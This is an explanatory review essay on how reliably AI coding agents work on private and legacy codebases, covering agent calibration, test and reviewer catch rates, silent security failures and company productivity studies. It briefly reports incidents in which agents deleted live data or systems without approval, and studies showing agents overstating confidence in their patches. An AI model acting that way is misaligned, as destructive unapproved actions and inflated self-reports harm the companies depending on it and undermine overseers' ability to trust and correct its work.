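Most gaps in the information the agent needed became visible only during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that has to ask all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

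Scores have risen sharply since then. Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The score appears to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved in three attempts. Some of the rise may come from changed conditions, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but about 24% in the paper. Developers could also have trained on the 200 public tasks. Training does help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for relevant questions, it became better at asking, and practice on database tasks carried over to software tasks.

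Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not cover every private requirement. The system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available, but an agent working overnight on a system whose developers have left has no such person to ask. A careful agent can also recognise each gap in the benchmark's requirements, such as a parser with no specified fallback value. The billing system has no such visible gap, so the agent would ask only if it already suspected that the odd-looking code might have a reason.

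### Stated confidence and actual success

A company could also ask an agent how sure it is of each change and send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. This works best if the agent's confidence is calibrated, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines as being correct on a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$. For example, 80% of the changes that an agent rates at 80% should be right.

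In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents write patches for 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent using the same model then read each patch and the code, without running anything, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that passed | Ability to tell good patches from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
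| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Faulty tests in this benchmark explain only part of the gap. If the tests for 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, and GPT-5.2-Codex actually solved those tasks as often as the others, its true success rate would be 50%, still far below 73%.

The scores in the last column use the same scale as those for Advani's detectors, where guessing scores 0.5. These scores matter more than the size of the overestimate, because a company can correct a constant overestimate. When the researchers rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its results, the average calibration error fell to one percentage point, but the rescaled estimates did not identify wrong patches any better. Similarly, an agent that answered "35%" for every patch would be calibrated overall, but its estimates would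 not help a company choose which patches to review.

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards (0.62 versus 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex), although the difference could be chance. A wrong patch may look convincing once it is finished. In one task, the reviewing agent estimated an 85% chance of success for a one-line fix that made a library catalogue fetch an extra identifier. When prompted to look for bugs, it found that another function still left the identifier out of the response, and it lowered its estimate to 25% for the patch, which did fail. Across the three models, this prompt cut the share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%.

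*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. That study found the confidence scores useful for ranking, but Kaddour and colleagues mostly did not, so their usefulness probably depends on the task.

Neither study compares familiar with unfamiliar code. Shi and colleagues compared them for small models and found that confidence hardly distinguished the two. A possible reason, given in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is that a model that classifies code may rely on surface features that correlated with the right answer in its training data. Those features can mean something different in an unfamiliar codebase.

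Distribution shift can also undo an earlier correction. Suppose an agent resolves 70% of public tasks, and a company adjusts the agent's estimates to average 70% on those tasks. If the agent resolves 45% of tasks on the company's own code and its estimates don't change, they will be 25 points too high on average. The company would have to repeat the adjustment on its own tasks, which requires a reliable way to tell which changes were correct.

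### Public evidence and private code

These studies mostly used public code, and many of the models are well behind current ones. Yang and colleagues state that their sample leaves out proprietary enterprise codebases, and Tang and colleagues state that theirs underrepresents private projects. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to notice.

For silent failure to be more common on private code, it isn't enough for agents to make more mistakes there. If an agent gets a share $w$ of its changes wrong, and a check or the agent's own report reveals a share $d$ of those, the share of all changes that fail silently is

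$$s = w(1-d).$$

If an agent got 30% of changes wrong on public code and half of those errors were detected, 15% of its changes would fail silently. If it got 55% wrong on private code, at least 73% of those errors would have to be detected to keep the silent failure rate from exceeding 15%.

Detection could be better or worse on private code. Misused libraries that cause crashes make $d$ larger, and so do agents that can't get the build system to work and give up without submitting anything. Thin tests and unwritten rules make $d$ smaller, and so do agents that seldom check their finished work, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Alibaba's feature requests.

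*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measurement, reporting on 579 attempts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from Meta's monorepo. The agent produced 353 patches that passed the hidden tests and 64 that failed them. The other 162 attempts evidently ended with an empty patch, so only 28% of the failures came with a non-empty patch, compared with 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Mehta's experiment.

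The model, the tasks and probably the harness also differed, so this comparison doesn't establish that failures are much easier to notice on private code. The empty patches may have come from problems with Meta's tools rather than from the agent recognising its limits. The 64 wrong patches were shown to be wrong by tests that the agent never saw, and could have gone unnoticed on code without such tests.

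A direct comparison would need to run the same agent and harness on matched public and private tasks and judge every change independently. For each wrong change, researchers would record whether the agent submitted it, whether any available check failed, and whether the agent expressed doubt in its work report. Meta's benchmark already has private tasks and hidden tests, so it mainly lacks a matched public set and a record of what the agent reported.

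## What tests, reviewers and automated checks catch

Only tests, reviewers and automated checks can keep an agent's wrong change out of the product after it is submitted, and each of them misses many errors. When researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, they found that a fifth of the patches previously counted as solved now failed. In a 2026 benchmark, human reviewers and the best AI reviewer together missed 18% of the known bugs in public code. Comparing the new version's output with the old version's is far more exact, but it works best when the two are supposed to behave identically.

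### The share of accepted changes that are wrong

Suppose a company's tests pass every correct change and catch 70% of the wrong ones. If an agent gets 80 of 100 changes right, the tests let through 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 7% of the 86 accepted changes are wrong. If the same agent gets only 45 right on an unfamiliar codebase, the tests let through an average of 16.5 of the 55 wrong ones, so 27% of the accepted changes are wrong.

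In general, if $p$ is the share of changes that are correct and $c$ is the share of wrong changes that the checks catch, the share of accepted changes that are wrong is

$$e = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

| Changes the agent gets right | Checks catch 50% | Checks catch 70% | Checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 45% | 37.9% | 26.8% | 10.9% |

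The same checks therefore let through almost four times the share of errors on the unfamiliar code. To bring that share back to 7%, the checks would have to catch 94% of the wrong changes.

These figures assume the same catch rate on both codebases, although it could be lower or higher on private code.

### Compilers, type checkers and existing tests

A compiler or type checker rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, for example by calling a function that doesn't exist or passing one the wrong type of value, so it helps catch misuse of private libraries. It doesn't check whether a valid calculation is the right one. In the COBOL interest example, it would accept either rounding or truncating, because both are valid Python.

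Tests can catch wrong behaviour only in situations that somebody thought to test. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed it. They fail when a test uses a number as the password.

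To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for untested code near each fix. They also had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write more tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

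These scores suggest that the original tests caught roughly 56% of the top agent's wrong patches, assuming every rejected patch was wrong. The agent failed the original tests on 21.2% of the tasks and failed only the stronger tests on another 16.6%. If tests caught the same share of wrong patches on a codebase where an agent gets 45% of changes right, 35% of the accepted changes would be wrong.

Some of the rejected patches were probably correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies of whether patches are correct, notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because the tests were tied to details of the human fix. OpenAI's audit showed that some of the original tests have the same fault.

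A company's existing tests may catch less than the benchmark's, because the benchmark includes tests written for the particular fix. Existing tests can show that a change broke something, but they usually can't show that it does what the developer asked for. Tests for harder tasks can also be weak. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI found tests in that benchmark that checked too little.

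Running only some of the tests lets more errors through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark ran only test files that the human fix had changed. According to Wu and colleagues, that study ran all the available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed and found that 68 (7.8%) were wrong. A company with a slow test suite takes the same risk if it tells its agents to run only the tests that seem relevant.

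### Tests that have gone out of date

A test can also stop being useful when the code around it changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to how jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, indents its output. Some tests failed because they checked for the old layout. Another still passed, but only because it removed line breaks before comparing the text, so it couldn't detect the new indentation. The developer who made the change also had to add a test for behaviour that no existing test covered. The researchers call these breaking, stale and missing tests.

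The TEBench benchmark has 314 changes from ten Java projects. Agents received the new code with the old tests and had to update the tests. The researchers then compared the tests each agent had changed or added with the developers' own changes and additions. Seven combinations of model and harness from early 2026 had F1 scores between 45.7% and 49.4%. The average was 60% for breaking tests, 53% for missing ones and 36% for stale ones.

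Agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, so they often missed stale tests, which still pass. On average, they found only 42% of the stale tests that the developers had updated, even though the prompt warned that passing tests were not enough. The scores may be slightly too low, since careful developers might choose to update different tests. But a codebase that agents maintain for years could accumulate many tests that always pass and no longer check much.

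A simple program that listed every test mentioning the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did. It also produced over 39,000 false alarms across the benchmark, so no developer could use its list directly.

### Tests the agent writes itself

If a codebase has few tests, an agent can write its own. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how strong such tests are. They gave agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source programs, without the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each. They ran each suite on the real program and on an average of 74 faulty copies, each violating one requirement.

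| Model | Tests that pass on the real program | Faulty copies caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The last column shows how well the models wrote the program from the same specification. They evidently understood the requirements, but their tests covered too few cases. In one program, a command had to accept several file paths, and the faulty copy ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single path and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two.

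The faults were deliberately narrow. Most made only one reference test fail, out of 679 for a typical program. An agent's ordinary mistakes probably affect more of a program's behaviour, so the agent's tests should catch more than half of them.

However, tests and code from the same agent can share a misunderstanding. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks with two older models. Of the patches that passed model-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. After Claude revised its patches using the results of the generated tests, 22 more patches passed those tests, but the number that passed them and failed the hidden tests rose by 14, so much of the apparent improvement was false. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong expectation in an agent's test can also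 redirect a repair, which could lead the agent to change correct code.

An easy precaution is to run a new test on the old code, because a test that also passes there is no evidence that the change fixed anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents had written and developers had merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly expected, because faster code should give the same results and ordinary tests don't measure speed. But 9 of the 30 merged fixes whose speed the researchers measured brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

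A test that fails before a fix and passes after it can still misjudge other patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best agent configuration on the SWEPatchTest benchmark wrote such tests for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in a sample of other attempts for only 9% of tasks. That standard is strict, since one misjudged patch fails a task, but a company needs its tests to judge changes that nobody has seen before.

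### Static analysis and 170 silent security failures

A static analysis tool searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, so it can find weaknesses that ordinary inputs never trigger. In a study by Bai and colleagues, seven agent systems attempted 150 Python security tasks and produced 1,030 usable results. Of these, 252 passed the functional checks but were flagged by the security scanner or the exploitability risk score. Manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures, so about a third of the flagged results were false alarms.

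| Category | Confirmed failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a needed protection is missing | 82 (48.2%) | The agent left default login details unchanged in code that handles authentication |
| Introduction: the repair adds a new weakness | 52 (30.6%) | The agent wrote a secret signing key into the code |
| Inadequacy: the protection is incomplete | 36 (21.2%) | The agent tried to keep users inside one folder by comparing file paths as plain text |

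Incomplete protections had the highest average risk score, 17.7 out of 100, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for new weaknesses. They may also be easy to overlook, because a reviewer who sees that the agent added a protection may assume it works. But the human raters judged a larger share of the omissions to be critical.

Four of the seven systems divided the work among roles, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, all of which used the same model. These systems produced 115 of the failures. In 87 of those failures, a reviewer missed a problem that began in the plan or design. In one task, the planner broke a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but didn't mention restricting which files users could request. The programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the requested functions were there and approved the code.

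The study doesn't give a miss rate for AI reviewers, because it collected only failures that remained in the final code. It also can't measure how many vulnerabilities the scanner missed, because those that triggered neither the scanner nor the risk score never reached manual review. Bai and colleagues also used an old model and chose many tasks to explore particular kinds of failure, so 170 in 1,030 is not a general failure rate.

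Scanners work best on dangerous code that looks similar in many programs, such as code that passes outside input to a system command. A standard scanner has no pattern for detecting code that breaks one company's invoice-rounding rule.

### Comparison with the old program

Comparing outputs revealed errors in COBOL migrations, and it can also check bug fixes. The 2025 study of solved SWE-bench tasks used a tool called PatchDiff to compare each AI patch with the human fix. Wu and colleagues report that 260 of the 877 patches differed from the human fix in suspicious ways when run on generated inputs, and that the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of these.

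The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Between 29% and 95% of the sample was wrong, depending on those 51. Automated comparison found differences in behaviour easily, but it was often unclear from the bug reports which behaviour was right.

A company usually has no human-written fix to compare with the agent's code, so it can only compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. That comparison is enough for a migration or a refactoring, which should not change the program's behavior. A new feature changes some behavior on purpose, so a person has to separate the intended differences from the mistakes.

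Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games have an even more exact check. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that they were using AI to reconstruct the code from the finished programs, work that had taken volunteer teams years. The original source code is usually unpublished, so the agents could not simply recall it. TechSpot explained that month in *Decompilation on Steroids* that the result can be checked automatically against the original game. Under the strictest standard these projects use, the rebuilt source must compile to exactly the same machine code.

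With a check that exact, the catch rate $c$ for wrong behaviour is close to 100%, so almost no wrong code gets accepted even if most attempts fail. The agent can try again until the two match. These news reports don't include measured success rates, but they suggest agents can do difficult work on unfamiliar code when every error is visible. An exact match doesn't show that the agent chose sensible names or comments, which matter to whoever maintains the code next.

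Egashira and colleagues point out that an agent rebuilding existing software can check its work against the original, whereas an agent writing new software starts with only a written description. Most company work has no such original to check against. Adding a discount rule to a billing system falls between the two cases, because the old program shows the correct result for invoices without the discount but not for those with it.

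### Human review

Human reviewers can judge things that tests rarely measure, such as whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its changes passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes by hand and found none ready to merge.

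Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three lacked proper documentation and three had formatting problems. One also had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for a typical task. Both projects have unusually high standards, so code like this might be acceptable elsewhere.

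In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a percentage of this human baseline. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

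Some of these rejections were for poor style, but in others the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

Neither study measures how many bugs reviewers miss, but the Microsoft-led benchmark that Yang and colleagues used to test AI reviewers gives a rough figure. Human reviewers had caught about half of its known bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were found later. The true catch rate is probably lower, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The figure also depends on how the researchers searched for bugs.

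Knowing that code came from an AI doesn't seem to make reviewers more thorough. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written but reviewed it no more thoroughly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or only that the code needed more explanation.

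### AI review

An AI reviewer reads the code change itself, while a tool like FaithDetector checks only the agent's report about the change. The table shows how many known bugs in public code each model caught in its five most important comments in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
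| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Every model did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which limits how much a second reviewer adds. With people catching half of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 catching 71.9%, the two together would catch 86% if their misses were unrelated. They actually caught 82.1%, which is still much better than either alone. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were relatively better at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

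The combined figure assumes that the person and the AI review the code separately. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI review as a starting point. Those given an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but didn't find a larger number of serious ones. A company that wants the benefit of both could ask its reviewer to read the change before seeing the AI's comments.

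Another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found much lower detection rates. The best systems detected only about a third of 174 known defects, all from changes that a project had already merged. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The study also tested simpler systems, which worked from the changed lines in a single pass or revised their own review. In the table above, the two oldest models also find fewer than half of the bugs discovered after merging, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

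Pereira and colleagues also found that an AI reviewer whose comments are rated useful may still miss most bugs. Their AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A company that asks its developers whether they like an AI reviewer could therefore overestimate how many bugs it catches.

AI reviewers rarely run the code. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did so in under 10% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Reviewers missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that were themselves bug fixes. Some also relied on misleading comments in the code, which could be a particular problem in an old system whose comments no longer match the code. A prompt that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents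 improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

More exploration won't help if the rule isn't in the repository. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions that each broke an industry convention. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flight cycles had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the convention. Five functions per experiment are too few to give the exact rates much weight, but the aircraft case is much like the rounding rule in the billing system. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule sees only a valid condition. If a written requirement said "inspect when either limit is reached", an AI reviewer could recognise the mistake, and a test with only one limit reached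 would catch it every time.

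## Field studies and incident reports from companies

Companies already let agents change large amounts of private code, but they mostly measure how much more their developers produce. At Microsoft, engineers who took up command-line agents merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. Another software company nearly doubled its output per developer in ten months but saw hardly any gain in its older code. Neither these studies nor public incident reports contain much evidence about wrong changes that nobody noticed. In the best-known incidents, the agent was able to delete live data or systems without anyone's approval.

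### Randomised trials

A productivity trial compares people working with AI to people working without it, so the result depends on how well the person knows the code as well as how well the agent reads it. An agent that struggles with a private codebase can still save time for a new employee who doesn't know the code either, while a better agent may save no time for someone who wrote most of it.

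METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from mature open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it made them about 20% faster. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, suggests that AI had little to offer developers who knew the code so well, and that they had too little practice using AI.

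Those models are long out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the estimates are as follows.

| Group | Time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 71 minutes | 61 to 83 |
| Returning developers | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 |
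| New developers | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 |

Neither later result clearly differs from no effect. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. They seem to have gained less than the returning developers, although they should have gained more if mature code were the main obstacle. The intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and an agent cuts three of them to one hour each and the other seven to nine hours each. AI saves 34% of the time, but if the developer withholds the three best tasks, the measured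 saving will be only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

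A newer design gives everyone AI and varies only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one research task, so it can't show whether the newer model would help as much with a company's billing system. But the same design would work there, since nobody has to give up AI to take part.

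Trials inside companies mostly tested earlier tools that suggested code while a person typed. Google had nearly 100 engineers do a realistic task in its internal development environment. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports that those with AI features were about 21% faster. In a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, productivity rose by 26% on average, but mostly among junior developers, according to a summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing, much like the developers in METR's first trial.

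The third company trial, *Dear Diary* (2024), followed engineers for three weeks during their normal work. RDEL's *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?* reports a sample of 228 engineers, some newly given GitHub Copilot, some asked to use no AI and some who already used it. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of changes they merged. Three weeks is a short time to learn a tool, and the number of merged changes varies a lot from person to person, so the trial could have missed a moderate gain.

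Google was testing its own tools, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. None of these trials compared private code with public code or old code with new. They show that AI can help on company code and that the person's knowledge affects how much it helps.

### Output after companies adopted agents

The main evidence on 2026 agents comes from records of ordinary work. Most studies of these records count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can review before merging them into the product.

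*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It compared the number of pull requests merged by engineers who had used either tool in the second week of January 2026 with a prediction of how many they would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never adopted either. Through late April, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over those four months.

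Engineers chose whether to adopt, so the adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the prediction didn't account for. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%). This makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than the others', but an important project that began in January could still have raised it.

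The same engineers also merged more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools more, from 15% more with three days of use to 50% more with five or more. Small coding tasks could explain some of the increase, because a week full of them gives an engineer more reasons to use the tool and more pull requests to merge.

Copilot CLI was associated with a 24.9% gain and Claude Code with an 11.4% gain, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different work, or that Microsoft may have adapted its own harness to how its engineers work. The second explanation would fit the experiments in which local knowledge mattered most when an agent could not easily get it otherwise. But the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot, and they tested neither explanation. They also did not measure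 the quality of the merged code or compare old and new codebases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates old code from new. It studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis. Developers could use Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit, so the researchers consider the results closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

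Output per developer did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. Pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into more of them.

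Most of the gains came in repositories created since 2022, with almost none in older ones. All of this code is private and belongs to the same company, so its absence from public training data can't by itself explain the difference. Microsoft's earlier comparison of C# and C++ suggested the same.

But the result doesn't prove that agents handle old code badly. The company's core dates from 2012 and is in Ruby, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, so the difference may reflect the language rather than the code's age. Developers may also have spent their extra capacity on new products because the company wanted new products, or avoided giving agents work in the core because a mistake there could affect more customers. In either of these last two cases, output would rise mainly in the new repositories even if agents did each task equally well in both. Separating the explanations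 would require comparing the outcomes of similar tasks in old and new repositories, including attempts developers abandoned.

### Quality after output doubled

Reviewers at this company came to handle about twice as many pull requests each. Automated tools soon reviewed a larger share of changes than people did, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did later fixes.

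A flat rate still means more faults in total when output doubles. At a 2% reversal rate, a team that merges 100 changes a month reverses two, and a team that merges 200 reverses four. The rate also includes only mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose 10% of merged changes are wrong and people later notice 60% of those. They reverse 6% of all changes and miss the other 4%. If the share of wrong changes rises to 15% and people notice only 40% of them, they still reverse 6% but miss 9%. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but the possibility makes a flat reversal rate weak evidence of constant quality when human review is getting thinner.

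Denisov-Blanch, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the study of the doubling target, describes an earlier case with a worse outcome, in which a company's pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI. Rework, meaning changes to recently written code, rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, and code quality fell by 9%. By the researchers' measure of useful output, the company produced only 1% more, though it would have considered the project a success if it had counted only pull requests. The tools dated from 2025 or before, so the case may overstate the rework that current agents cause.

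Gains from AI tools can also shrink between writing code and finishing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive generations of AI tools together increased commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. The figures cover GitHub activity in general, with no separate estimate for old enterprise systems.

Even studies of the same tools are hard to combine because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. It concludes that AI can improve productivity, but that the evidence doesn't support a single conclusion for all settings.

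### Estimates for mature code and rare languages

The most direct estimates of how a codebase affects productivity come from the Stanford group. Its data cover more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies and come mostly from private repositories. Because pull requests vary so much in size, the group trained a model to rate each code change as a panel of 10 to 15 experts would, including how much work it represents and how easy it is to maintain.

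The table combines the ranges from Denisov-Blanch's slides with those in *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025). The figures for new and existing projects come from 136 teams at 27 companies.

| Kind of work | Gain on simple tasks | Gain on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Existing projects | 15% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Popular languages, such as Python and Java | 20% to 25% | 10% to 15% |
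| Less popular languages, such as COBOL and Haskell | 0% to 5% | −5% to 5% |

Denisov-Blanch calls these figures rough guidelines. They describe gains observed in teams that were not randomly assigned, so teams that maintain COBOL may differ from Python teams in much more than their language. The slides also include a curve in which gains shrink as a codebase grows, but Denisov-Blanch describes it as an illustration, not measured data.

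These effect sizes are probably out of date, because the data for new and existing projects end in early 2025, before agents could solve nearly every problem even in Brainfuck. Still, the study of the doubling target found an effect in the same direction with tools from as late as April 2026, which is some evidence that AI still works less well on mature code. The two findings are not fully independent, since Denisov-Blanch contributed to both.

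Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed 20 million pull requests from 1,000 companies. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025) reports that companies with full adoption merged about twice as many pull requests, and that the average pull request grew by 18%. Chance is unlikely to explain the doubling in a dataset this large, but companies that adopt AI fully may also be growing faster or building more new products, and a larger sample wouldn't remove those differences.

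### Companies' own accounts of migrations

Large companies often publish how much their engineers use AI, which is easier to measure than whether the code is correct. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that agents write about half of the company's code, according to The Stack. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon aimed for 80% of its developers to use its AI coding tool every week. Neither figure measures how often the code was wrong or how much of it was in old systems.

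Harbaugh and Davis describe how their company, LaunchDarkly, used AI to rewrite the oldest part of its web interface, 66,000 lines that had accumulated problems for more than twelve years. The team had six weeks, a $10,000 budget for running the models and an instruction not to disrupt any customer. It had to prepare the codebase for agents first, and found that people still had to step in when the agents' independent work failed.

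That budget comes to about 15 cents per line. Claude Code's single pass over the shopping mall system cost about a seventh of a cent per line, but lost many of the old rules. Although the two projects used different technology and a budget is not actual spending, the hundredfold difference gives an idea of how much more a team may set aside to replace a system that customers depend on.

Wisedocs redesigned its AI pipeline because it could not keep up with customer growth in 2025 and had become too complicated to update. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on New vs Legacy Codebases* (Linkov, 2026) describes how Linkov, who leads machine learning there, used the redesign to compare agents on the new and legacy code. Better agents saved work but still left some of it unfinished, and Linkov argues that cleaning up a codebase can be worthwhile before the next model arrives. On this view, a company can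 make its code more familiar to an agent by making it more conventional, as well as by giving the agent more information.

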